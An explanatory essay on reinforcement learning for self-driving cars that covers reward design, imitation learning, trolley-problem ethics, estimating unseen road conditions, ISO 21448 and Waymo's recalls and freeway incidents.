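# Reinforcement learning in self-driving cars: incomplete specification, unavoidable crashes and how unpredictability is tested

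## How a car learns to drive by reward, and what the trolley problem asks of it

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for what followed, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In a self-driving car, engineers call this program a policy, a learned function that maps what the car observes to what it does next. Engineers write a reward function, a formula that scores each step of driving during training, and the training process searches for a policy that scores well on it. They don't specify the right manoeuvre for each situation, because listing every situation would be impossible. As a result, they may not know until they test the policy what it will do in a situation they didn't think of.

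The most awkward of these situations is an unavoidable collision, in which every manoeuvre the car could make ends in a crash. Public discussion of such cases usually starts from the trolley problem, a thought experiment about a runaway tram that moral philosophers were debating decades before commercial driverless rides began. How well the trolley problem fits a learned policy depends on how the learning works.

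### One street as a Markov decision process

Suppose a car is on a narrow street where a delivery van stands half in its lane and a cyclist is coming the other way. The usual mathematical model of such a task is a Markov decision process, which divides the drive into short time steps. At step $t$, the state $s_t$ includes the car's speed and position, the van, the cyclist and the kerb. The policy $\pi$ outputs an action $a_t$, such as braking or steering around the van. The world then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, with probabilities that depend only on $s_t$ and $a_t$. This is the Markov property, and it requires the state to include any past information that affects what happens next. The reward function returns a number $r_t$, which is slightly positive for progress, negative for harsh braking and very negative for hitting the cyclist.

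The return is the sum of these rewards over the whole drive. Since nobody can be sure what the cyclist will do, training maximises the expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all the ways the drive could unfold when $\pi$ controls the car, and $T$ is the last step. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, unless $\gamma = 1$, when all rewards count equally.

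In the van example, suppose that pulling out at once earns 10 points if all goes well and carries a 0.1% chance of a crash, which loses 1,000 points. Its expected return is 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000, or about 9. Waiting for the cyclist earns 8 points with no risk of a crash, so training favours pulling out. If engineers triple the crash penalty, the expected return from pulling out drops to about 7 and training favours waiting, although they have written no rule about vans or cyclists in either case.

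For real values there is *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report by Hao He, Haisong Liu and colleagues at the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi. The reinforcement-learning part of their system, DriveRL, takes as its state five snapshots a fifth of a second apart, covering up to 96 road users, the local map, the traffic lights and two goal points along the route. (One snapshot would not show that the cyclist is slowing down.) An action is a pair of numbers: how fast the acceleration changes and how fast the wheels turn. The reward at each step is

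$$r_t = h_t + (1-d_t)\left(g_t + \frac{1}{110}\prod_{k=1}^{6} q_{t,k}\right)$$

where $h_t$ is a penalty for a serious safety event, $d_t$ is 1 if such an event ends the drive and 0 otherwise, and $g_t$ is a one-time bonus for reaching the goal. The six $q$ scores, each between 0 and 1, cover safety, compliance and comfort. Because the formula multiplies them, a zero on any one wipes out the other five, and a policy that scores 0.9 on all six keeps only 53% of the available reward. A training drive lasts 110 steps, or 22 seconds, and $\gamma$ is 0.99, so a reward on the last step weighs about a third as much as the same reward on the first.

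DriveRL starts from random settings. During training it draws its actions from a probability distribution, so it tries actions that nobody showed it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation then raises the probability of actions that led to a better return than a second network had predicted and lowers the probability of the rest. This process repeats throughout training.

### Copying people, and why the crashes happen in simulation

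The main alternative to reinforcement learning is imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy recorded human driving. *DriveMLP* (2026) calls it the dominant method in practice, because it scales well to large collections of recorded drives. Imitation learning needs no reward function, and the policy can learn without crashing.

The weakness of imitation learning appears once the policy drives. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026; CARLA is a driving simulator) explains that training reduces error only in the states the human expert visited, while on the road the policy's own small errors carry it into states the expert never demonstrated. If it pulls out around the van half a metre too late, the recordings contain little about how to recover, because human drivers seldom do that. Its next action is therefore a worse guess than the last, and the errors compound.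 This is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it meets on the road. *DriveMLP* describes a second weakness, causal confusion, in which the policy may rely on a pattern that merely accompanies good driving. For instance, stationary cars in recordings mostly stay stationary, so a copying policy might treat its own zero speed as a reason not to move off.

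Reinforcement learning directly addresses the first weakness, because the policy is trained on the consequences of its own mistakes. The Xiaomi results give some idea of how much this helps. On the largest test set of nuPlan, a simulation benchmark that scores driving from 0 to 100, *DriveZero* reports 95.16 for DriveRL and 93.53 for the recorded human drives when all other traffic follows its recording. When other vehicles react, the scores are 94.25 and 80.32, but this comparison is less fair because a replayed human cannot respond to traffic that has changed. Even the narrower gap probably overstates DriveRL's advantage a little, since the benchmark and DriveRL's reward function both score safety, compliance and comfort.

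A further experiment in the same work suggests that the advantage may lie in DriveRL's ability to demonstrate routes that human drivers did not take. The team trained a camera-only planner in three ways and tested it on a second benchmark. The planner scored 93.92 when it copied human trajectories and 93.61 when it copied DriveRL's trajectories on the same routes. It scored 94.41 when it also copied DriveRL's trajectories to alternative destinations from the same starting scenes.

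Most developers can use both imitation and reinforcement learning. In *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) recommend imitation for training a first competent policy and reinforcement learning for refining it towards long-run goals such as safety margins. *DriveMLP* combines the two more closely by using a reinforcement-learning algorithm with supervision from human demonstrations.

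Nobody proposes letting an untrained policy explore on public roads. Xu and colleagues note that a policy often needs millions of interactions before it converges, and that unconstrained trial and error includes collisions. DriveRL trained in 196,608 simulated worlds at once for about 21 hours. If each of its 2,400 updates used a fresh set of drives, that comes to roughly 330 years of simulated driving, with more or less random steering at first.

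The drawback is that the policy learns how other people behave from the simulator. In DriveRL's standard setup, the surrounding cars obey a simple car-following rule, and pedestrians replay their recorded paths whatever the car does. For the small fleet that Xiaomi has run on real roads, the team switched to a setup in which the policy also drives some of the surrounding cars, reasoning that rule-based and replayed traffic does not respond as real drivers do. The change made little difference on the benchmark, which the team attributes to the benchmark's traffic being rule-based.

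### Waymo's Driver, Simulator and Critic

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has described its system in two posts, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) and *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026). The system has three parts, which Waymo adapts from a single large model. The Driver plans the car's path, and a separate onboard validation layer checks each plan before the car follows it. The Simulator generates traffic for training and testing. The Critic scores simulated and real driving on safety, traffic law, smoothness and comfort. (Waymo's Critic is an evaluation system, whereas reinforcement-learning papers also use "critic" for the network that predicts the return.) The full-sized models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour.

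Waymo uses reinforcement learning in what it calls the inner loop, where the Driver acts in the Simulator and receives rewards or penalties for what it does. In an outer loop, the Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's real trips, Waymo generates better alternatives as training data, and the revised Driver goes through the Simulator and a safety review before release. The outer loop looks closer to learning from corrected examples than to trial and error. Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers and now has far more miles from its driverless cars.

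The August post describes the Simulator in more detail. Waymo compares replaying a recording to stepping into a video, because the surrounding traffic moves but doesn't react to the car. If the Driver brakes for a car that cuts across three lanes, the vehicle behind should brake too. In closed-loop simulation, other road users react to the tested car, and Waymo treats this as a condition for using reinforcement learning at all. Waymo also argues that nobody can find every edge case by driving on real roads, and it uses closed-loop simulation to look for some of the rarest ones before its cars meet them.

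*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, February 2026) announced a simulator built on Genie 3, a model pre-trained on a large, varied set of videos. The simulator can produce camera and lidar data for situations the fleet has never observed. Whether a policy learns the right lesson from these situations depends on how realistic they are, and Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that not all experts are convinced.

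Waymo uses a separate Critic so that the Driver does not evaluate itself. That is sensible, but the separation is only partial because all three parts derive from the same model. A blind spot in that model, such as a failure to register an odd vehicle, could in principle affect the Driver, the simulated traffic and the Critic's scores. Real trips are the check on this. Neither post gives the reward function or the share of the Driver's behaviour that comes from reinforcement learning, so an outsider who sees a Waymo car make a mistake has no basis for blaming it on reinforcement learning.

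### The tram, the tunnel and the road

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track the driver enters will die. She compared the driver with a judge who can save five hostages from a mob only by having an innocent man executed. Foot asked why most people accept steering toward the one man but are appalled by the execution, when one person dies and five live in both cases. Her answer was that the driver will injure someone either way and should injure as few people as possible, while the judge would injure one person in order to help others.

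Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, gave the choice to a bystander at a switch, who by doing nothing would let the five die rather than kill them. She thought the bystander may still turn the trolley, though a surgeon may not cut up one healthy man to give his organs to five patients. She also thought Foot's answer could not explain the difference. A car resembles Foot's driver more than Thomson's bystander, because it is already moving and will itself hit whoever is in its way.

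The philosopher Jason Millar adapted the trolley problem to self-driving cars in *An ethical dilemma* (Robohub, 2014). In his tunnel problem, you are riding in a self-driving car on a single-lane mountain road when a child trips and falls at the mouth of a tunnel. The car can either hit and kill the child or swerve into the wall and kill you. Millar was mainly interested in who should decide how the car responds, and he doubted that it should be the designers.

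All these stories fix the outcomes in advance, but a real car has to act on probabilities. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, points out that experts can confidently predict the results of only the most catastrophic crashes; a 70-year-old, for example, is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. Foot wrote that in real life the man on the track might find a foothold in the side of the tunnel and survive, but she deliberately set that uncertainty aside to test a moral principle.

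The stories also allow exactly two options, but a car near a tunnel can brake and swerve by any amount. Goodall suggests a third option, which is to swerve as far as possible without touching the wall, in the hope that the child moves enough to survive.

Trolley problems also specify the victims, whereas a real car has only probabilities. In Goodall's example, a car detects a pedestrian on the pavement ahead with 90% confidence, predicts a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and has 98% confidence that the next lane is clear. If the 70% assumes that she is really there, the chance of someone in the road is 63%, against a 2% chance of hitting a vehicle by changing lanes. Which option is worse also depends on how bad each crash would be, and someone has to put a number on that. Goodall would have the car compare options by expected harm, which is the probability of each possible injury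 multiplied by its severity, summed over the people at risk.

Goodall still values the trolley problem as a stress test. A car told only to maximise safety, and forced to hit one of two motorcyclists, would always choose the one wearing a helmet, and few people would accept that. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) uses human feedback to train a policy for such choices and evaluates it on 200 collision scenarios annotated by people. It treats every imminent collision as some form of trolley problem. This is right in a loose sense, because braking and swerving shift danger between people. But the gap a car leaves when it passes a cyclist also shifts danger, as Goodall observes of ordinary lane positioning, so the loose sense covers nearly all driving. Very little driving fits the strict version of the problem, which has two options and certain deaths.

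A car that learned by reward also differs from Foot's driver, who weighs the choice when it arises. In the tunnel case, the car's learned policy outputs the steering and braking that its training favoured. That depends on the penalties its engineers wrote and the crashes its simulator contained, possibly years earlier, and the engineers may never have considered a child at a tunnel mouth. People therefore have to find out what the car would choose before they can ask whether that choice is acceptable.

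### Three senses of unpredictability

A learned policy can be hard to predict without being random. DriveRL samples its actions at random during training, but in evaluation it always executes the most probable action, so identical inputs produce identical commands. The unpredictability of a learned policy comes from three other sources, and engineers can measure each of them.

One problem is untested conditions. A policy that was trained and passed its tests on dry streets may encounter black ice beside a parked van, and no test result shows what it will do there.

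Another is sensitivity, where a small change in input causes a large change in behaviour. For example, a policy that was waiting behind the van might pull out because the car's sensors place the oncoming cyclist ten centimetres further to the left. This is most likely when two actions have nearly equal expected returns. *DriveZero* includes an optional search that compares alternative actions while the car drives. The search overrides the policy's first choice only when another action scores better by a set margin, because a smaller difference may be noise.

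The last is variation between training runs. Two policies trained on the same reward function from different random settings can both do well on the test routes, yet one waits for the cyclist and the other squeezes past. If the two earn almost the same return, an engineer cannot tell from the reward function which behavior the next run will produce.

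## Why road conditions cannot all be listed, and what a policy does with those left out

Developers start by defining an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which they intend the car to drive itself, and specifying how it should behave there. Listing every condition the car will meet, and what it should do in each, would be one way to make a learned driving policy predictable, but nobody has managed to finish such a list. The policy still has to do something in the situations left out.

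### Two pages for all of California's roads

Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) uses about two pages of text to set out the domain California's regulators have approved. The domain includes freeways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, at every speed limit, at all hours, and in all rain and fog. The only weather that rules out driverless operation is widespread snow or ice on the road. The statement doesn't mention roadworks, school buses or police officers directing traffic.

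Waymo says it has designed its cars to reach a "minimal risk condition", which usually means stopping somewhere safe, if they encounter conditions outside their operating limits. This only works if the car can detect that it is outside those limits. If its software mistakes black ice for a wet road, the car keeps driving, even if its documented limits exclude ice.

A longer document would help less than expected, because each added factor multiplies the number of possible situations. Suppose engineers describe a situation by ten factors, such as road type, light, rain, surface, traffic density and the kind of obstruction ahead, and allow five values for each. That gives 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625 combinations, which would take about 19 years of driving to test at one minute each. A simulator can manage that, since Xiaomi's DriveRL trained on about 330 simulated years. With twenty factors, though,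 there are about 95 trillion combinations, and testing them would take around 180 million years. Even then, a value like "heavy rain" covers a huge range of actual rain, so a car that passes one test in heavy rain may fail another.

Rules can also conflict. Waymo's cars are supposed to avoid impeding priority vehicles, including buses, but they must also stay put while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo explained how these two rules had conflicted in a December 2025 recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. Some cars stopped for a school bus, determined that they might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on too early (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025).

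What I find hardest to plan for in this case is the timing.

The feature for priority vehicles had been in the software for some time without this result. The conflict appeared only after a release on 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions, and the software began to classify the cars as being in the way during these encounters. A set of 100 rules contains 4,950 pairs, and an update to another part of the system can make the two rules in any pair conflict.

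Finally, new kinds of event keep turning up. One is the traffic break, in which highway patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls never hearing of the practice before moving to California. Waymo's cars have also had trouble with a power cut and the crowds around a fireworks display in San Francisco, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, so an event that occurs on one ride in a million will happen to its fleet about once every two weeks.

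### Estimating the chance of something new

Although nobody can list the missing events, it is possible to estimate how often they will occur. The method goes back to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts, developed it while trying to break the German Enigma cipher. Suppose a developer has logged $n$ events and sorted them into types, and that $f_1$ of the types occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next event will be of a new type is

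$$\hat{p}_{\text{new}} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

If a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual events and 300 types occurred only once, the estimate is 300/10,000, or 3%.

This works because the next real event is in much the same position as an event taken out of the log. A removed event would have surprised someone who had seen only the other 9,999 if its type appeared nowhere else among them. That is true of exactly 300 events, one for each type that occurred once, so the next event has about a 3% chance of being a surprise too.

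The estimate has a margin of error, and the margin is large. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$p_{\text{new}} \le \frac{f_1}{n} + (1+\sqrt{2})\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}$$

For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and the second term is about 0.05, so the true figure in the example could be as high as 8%. The second term doesn't depend on $f_1$, so a developer with 10,000 events and no one-off types could still only rule out a figure above 5%. Reducing the margin to one percentage point would take about 255,000 events.

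The bound also applies to a single check at a log size chosen in advance. A developer who wants a bound that holds at every check as the log grows has to use a wider one. With a hundred planned checks, the bound at 10,000 events rises from 8% to about 10%.

I would put more weight on the assumptions than on the margin, however.

The estimate depends on how finely the developer divides events into types. If "roadworks" is one type, a fleet will soon have encountered it many times, but if each layout of cones is its own type, most will have occurred only once and the estimate rises sharply. The method also assumes that future events come from the same mix as past ones, so a log from city streets gives no reliable estimate for a fleet that has just started using freeways. Finally, the estimate measures how often new things happen, not how much harm they do, so a strange parade float counts as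 much as a collapsed bridge.

A road condition that has occurred only once or twice may be nearly as troublesome as one that has never occurred, because a policy rarely learns much from two examples. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good-Turing approach by setting a minimum number of examples per condition and estimating how much of real use will fall in conditions with fewer. This estimate is probably more useful to developers of self-driving cars than one covering only unseen conditions, since they could also use it to decide when the system should decline to act.

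### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

The international standard ISO 21448 addresses this problem under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, while a separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed sensor. For example, a camera may work as specified and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO 21448 calls the low sun a triggering condition because it exposes a weakness already in the design.

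The standard divides scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. If the car can't yet cope with black ice beside a parked van, that scenario is a known hazard if the team has identified it and an unknown one if nobody on the team has thought of it. Developers reduce the known hazards by improving the car or restricting where it drives. They search for unknown hazards in simulation and on the road, and the ones they find become known hazards they can work on. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) describes this as repeated rounds, each meant to leave fewer hazardous scenarios of both kinds.

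Each round takes a lot of work. According to the same study, engineers need units, boundary values and a way to measure ground truth before they can use a triggering condition in a statistical argument. For low sun, that might mean an angle above the horizon, a brightness and a direction of travel. They also need to know how often the condition occurs, and the obvious sources, such as weather records and road-maintenance reports, were not compiled for this purpose. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) argued that existing methods did little to help developers identify new factors.

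Once a team has a long list of rare conditions, it has to decide which to train on. Xu and colleagues suggest scoring each scenario $s$ by

$$V(s) = w_r R(s) + w_u U(s) + w_d D(s)$$

where $R$ is how dangerous the scenario is, $U$ is how uncertain the current model is about it, $D$ is how far it lies from the existing training data, and the $w$ terms are weights. They stress that rare and valuable are different things. A car may seldom meet a man in a dinosaur costume on the pavement, but if it already drives past him safely there is little to gain from more examples. The scores change as the model improves, so the team has to keep recalculating them. This is a sensible way to rank scenarios that somebody has recorded or imagined, but it can't rank the others.

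### What the policy does where its training runs out

A neural network produces an action for any input, even one unlike anything in its training. That action depends on what the network happened to learn from other situations, and it may show no sign of uncertainty. This makes a missing case harder to notice than in a hand-written table of rules, where it appears as a blank.

A car's own small errors can lead it into unfamiliar situations, which is the form of distribution shift that troubles imitation learning. *OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to correct this by giving two camera-based driving models, LTFv6 and VaVAM, different kinds of extra training. In one kind, the model copied more recorded human drives. In the others, it drove in closed loop and learned from the states it reached itself, with corrections from either human recordings or a "teacher", a second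 policy trained by reinforcement learning in a simpler simulator. The study then tested the models on 441 new scenes reconstructed from real drives.

| Extra training | LTFv6 scene score | LTFv6 at-fault collisions | VaVAM scene score | VaVAM at-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 10.2% | 3.9% | 18.6% |
| Copying recorded human drives | 12.8% | 26.0% | 25.2% | 12.8% |
| Own drives, corrected from human recordings | 32.9% | 17.1% | 30.7% | 11.0% |
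| Own drives, corrected by the teacher | 41.8% | 23.4% | 37.1% | 13.5% |

Extra copying reduced the average distance between LTFv6's planned paths and recorded human ones from 4.34 metres to 0.60 metres, but the model's score when it actually drove fell by half. A model can become very good at predicting what a human would do from the human's position and still be poor at driving from the positions it reaches itself.

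Comparing the second and third rows gives the cleanest test of distribution shift, because the corrections in both come from human recordings. Learning from its own drives raised LTFv6's score by 20 points but VaVAM's by only 5 to 6, not much more than the spread between runs. The larger gains with the teacher probably reflect its better driving as well as the choice of states.

A team that looked only at the overall score would also have missed a rise in at-fault collisions. LTFv6 had its best score with the teacher, but these collisions more than doubled compared with no extra training. One possible reason is that a model that leaves the road early has less opportunity to hit anyone.

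#### Cues that merely accompany the right action

Causal confusion can cause a policy to make mistakes even in familiar conditions. Suppose every van blocking a lane in the training data has its hazard lights on. A policy that pulls out whenever it detects flashing lights will earn the same return as one that checks whether the van is stationary. The two policies will act differently only when a van is reversing with its hazard lights on.

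In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) looked for this kind of shortcut by altering a planner's inputs and observing how its predictions changed. The planner learned by imitating an expert, and its input is a list of nearby objects instead of camera images, which makes it easy to change one thing at a time. They found that it understood some scenes poorly because it had seen too few kinds of obstacle. It had also learned shortcuts from the expert's rigid habits and overfitted to the expert's fixed set of trajectories. The planner still had the best results to date on three sets of test routes in the CARLA simulator. The tests evidently had much the same regularities as the training data, so the shortcuts worked there too.

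Reinforcement learning lets a policy try other actions, which can expose some false cues, but not those that hold throughout the simulator. If every simulated van flashes its lights only when parked, the policy can't learn by trial and error that a van with flashing lights may be moving.

#### Traffic that always gives way

Policies trained by reward can also depend on the simulator's mistakes. Many benchmarks surround the policy with cars controlled by a simple car-following rule, as DriveRL's standard setup does. These cars always brake when the policy cuts in front of them, so it may learn to cut in more sharply than any human driver would tolerate.

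*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) argues that planners can score highly in this traffic without anticipating what other drivers will do or negotiating with them. Its benchmark therefore tests each planner among several kinds of simulated driver, some of them much less cooperative. A planner that does well with one kind and badly with the rest has adapted to a particular traffic model rather than learned to drive in traffic generally. This is a different fault from an error in the reward function, which may be correct even when the simulated drivers behave unrealistically.

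One remedy is self-play, in which the policy also drives other cars, as in the setup Xiaomi used for its road fleet. However, copies of one policy may settle on conventions that people don't share. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies trained this way on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, as a step towards driving there. The study tried to reproduce Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system, but its policies did not perform as well. It examines which traffic rules they learned and where they drove differently from humans.

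A simulation can misrepresent the car as well as the traffic. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) criticises simulations that leave out errors in steering and braking, or that let the policy act only at long intervals, because both make the car look safer than it is. If the real brakes respond a fifth of a second later than the simulated ones, a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres further before stopping, so a policy that has learned to stop two metres short of a pedestrian will hit the pedestrian.

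All of this evidence comes from research systems in simulation. Commercial fleets have also had trouble with conditions their developers hadn't fully prepared for. Waymo's fleet is the best documented, although the company doesn't attribute any failure to reinforcement learning in the filings discussed here.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. The first roadworks problems listed in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), occurred in Phoenix the following April. Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in one event on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how it identified and responded to closures.

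On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between cones and into freeway lanes under construction. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that a passenger in one May incident said his car sped up despite construction signs and flashing lights, and that police chased it. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and on 8 June its Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 cars.

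According to the filing, the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, had been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. Better perception would address the first fault, but it wouldn't help a car that recognises the closure and enters anyway, perhaps to get clear of a vehicle merging too close, because its priorities are in the wrong order. Waymo doesn't say what the other hazards were or how many of the events had each cause.

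Waymo's remedy was new software that recognized construction zones better, gave them more weight against other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a closure. It began updating the cars on 16 June, started to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

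The fix failed on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the department cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. Waymo said that the Route 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too. It has to show that it has corrected the problem before its driverless cars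 can return to California's freeways.

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One was for closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. The other was for junctions where a person directs traffic. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished its update for this second recall on 6 November.

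In the terms of ISO 21448, closed freeway lanes had been a known hazard since April at the latest. Waymo had identified them, studied them and issued a remedy, but its cars still drove into one in November. This suggests that an entry such as "freeway construction zone" covers too many different situations for one fix. Closures differ in their cones, signs, lighting and surrounding traffic, and a change that works for May's layouts may not work for the next one. A Good-Turing count with a single type called "construction zone" would have recorded no new type on 5 November. The three cars also entered the same closure, so treating them as independent events would distort the count further.

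Software can also recognize a condition but respond too weakly, as an earlier recall shows. In May 2026 Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that they might be unable to cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

### School buses after the remedy

The school-bus recall followed a similar course, though the evidence about its fix is harder to interpret. Waymo's engineers identified the conflict between the two rules in October 2025. The company updated the 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November so that they would no longer prioritize getting out of the way over staying stopped. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions connected with the fault.

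Violations continued, and the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 20 that school year by 1 December (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025) and 24 by mid-January, the latest only days earlier (Ekbatani, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, 2026). In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars into whether the remedy had been adequate. Most of the incidents it was reviewing had happened after the remedy was in place (Reuters, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026.

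The update may have had some effect even though violations continued after it. A car can pass a stopped school bus for several reasons, and the recall addressed one of them, in which the car stops or begins to stop and then sets off too soon. The later violations could have come from the same conflict, from a failure to notice the stop arm, or from something else, and NHTSA's inquiry is meant to establish which. The absence of citations since March is encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a citation requires somebody to have seen or recorded the car. Still, Waymo's validation of the update and its installation across the fleet were not enough to end the violations.

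### Human drivers have no list either

A fair objection is that no driver meets this standard. Nobody gives a learner a complete list of road conditions, and a driving test covers very few of them. When Hogan first came across a traffic break, police cars were swerving across the road with their lights on. No rule in the driver's handbook came to mind, but Hogan slowed down and stayed behind them. People generally cope with new situations by relating them to familiar ones, and they tend to slow down when unsure.

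A learned policy can do something similar. Da Col and colleagues cite self-play policies that, after billions of simulated interactions, commit fewer infractions than human drivers. Those policies received exact positions for the road and the other vehicles, so they did not have to recognise a cone at night from a camera image. Waymo, citing its own experience, describes its technology as "highly transferable" to new environments, but it still validates the technology thoroughly before starting driverless operation in a new area. Its expansion to many cities and its overall crash rates, which compare well with those of human drivers, are evidence that the cars don't need to have practised on each street.

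The comparison with human drivers is less clear in particular situations. In December 2025 Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company believed its November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). That may be true, since human drivers also pass stopped school buses. But Waymo made the claim within weeks of the update, and the later violations are a reason to check it against the company's data.

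Human drivers make many different mistakes, and one driver who misreads a row of cones has little effect on what the next driver does. Cars that run the same software are likely to misread the cones in the same way, which would explain why three of them could enter one closure on the same day. Shared software also makes mistakes faster to correct. Waymo could update its whole driverless fleet within two weeks in June, and nobody can retrain several thousand human drivers that fast. Whether this benefits the public depends on whether the update also covers new layouts of cones.

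## Writing the reward and checking it for errors

Since developers can't list every road condition, they depend on the reward function to define good driving in the conditions they left out. To write it, they must decide how much to reward or penalize each outcome of a drive. Mistakes are easy to make and hard to see in the finished formula, but developers can find some of the worst ones with simple arithmetic before training starts.

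### Putting a whole drive into one number

Training compares policies by their expected return. If one policy is faster and another crashes less often, someone must decide how much weight the reward gives to time and to crashes before the algorithm can rank them. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) lists what the reward would have to include: progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience, and effects on people outside the car. Passengers, residents and regulators would weigh these differently, and the right weights may also vary by region.

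The items in the reward have different units. Breaking a traffic law can lead to a fine, hours in court or even time in prison, and there is no obvious rate for converting one into another. Progress is also hard to score. If the reward is proportional to the share of the route covered, a taxi that always stops halfway gets the same average reward as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though most passengers would much prefer the second taxi.

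Knox and colleagues suggest pricing everything in the reward in money. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Knox and colleagues knew of nobody who had trained a self-driving car this way. Engineers can also train for several objectives at once and choose the weights afterwards, but somebody still has to choose them before the car drives.

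Most driving rewards add up weighted terms. *PerlAD* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a driving system trained on recorded scenes, subtracts 30 points for hitting a vehicle, 50 for hitting a pedestrian and 10 for hitting a traffic cone. It also subtracts 30 points for crossing a double solid line and 10 for crossing a single one, while completing the planned path adds at most 1. Crossing a double line to avoid a stationary car is therefore penalized at least as much as hitting it. This probably matters less in PerlAD than in other systems, because its reinforcement learning mainly sets the speed and imitation learning supplies the path.

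Xiaomi's DriveRL multiplies the scores, but its engineers still had to decide how quickly each score falls from 1 to 0.

### Hints that can change the best policy

A reward that counts only arrivals and crashes gives a new policy little to learn from. A policy that steers at random almost never arrives, so its score rarely shows that one action was better than another. Engineers therefore add smaller rewards for behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, a practice called reward shaping.

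Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and found clear reward shaping in 13 of them. In some, the policy earned rewards for staying near the lane centre, overtaking or steering straight ahead. In others, it received penalties for changing lanes. Each of these hints is sometimes wrong. For example, a penalty for changing lanes makes a car less likely to move away from a pedestrian who is stumbling along the kerb.

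Objectives that people actually care about conflict too, since saving fuel discourages the hard acceleration that might avoid a crash. A trade between fuel and safety can still be worth making if it is weighted correctly, because people want both. But people don't value staying in the middle of the lane for its own sake, so giving up safety for it has no benefit.

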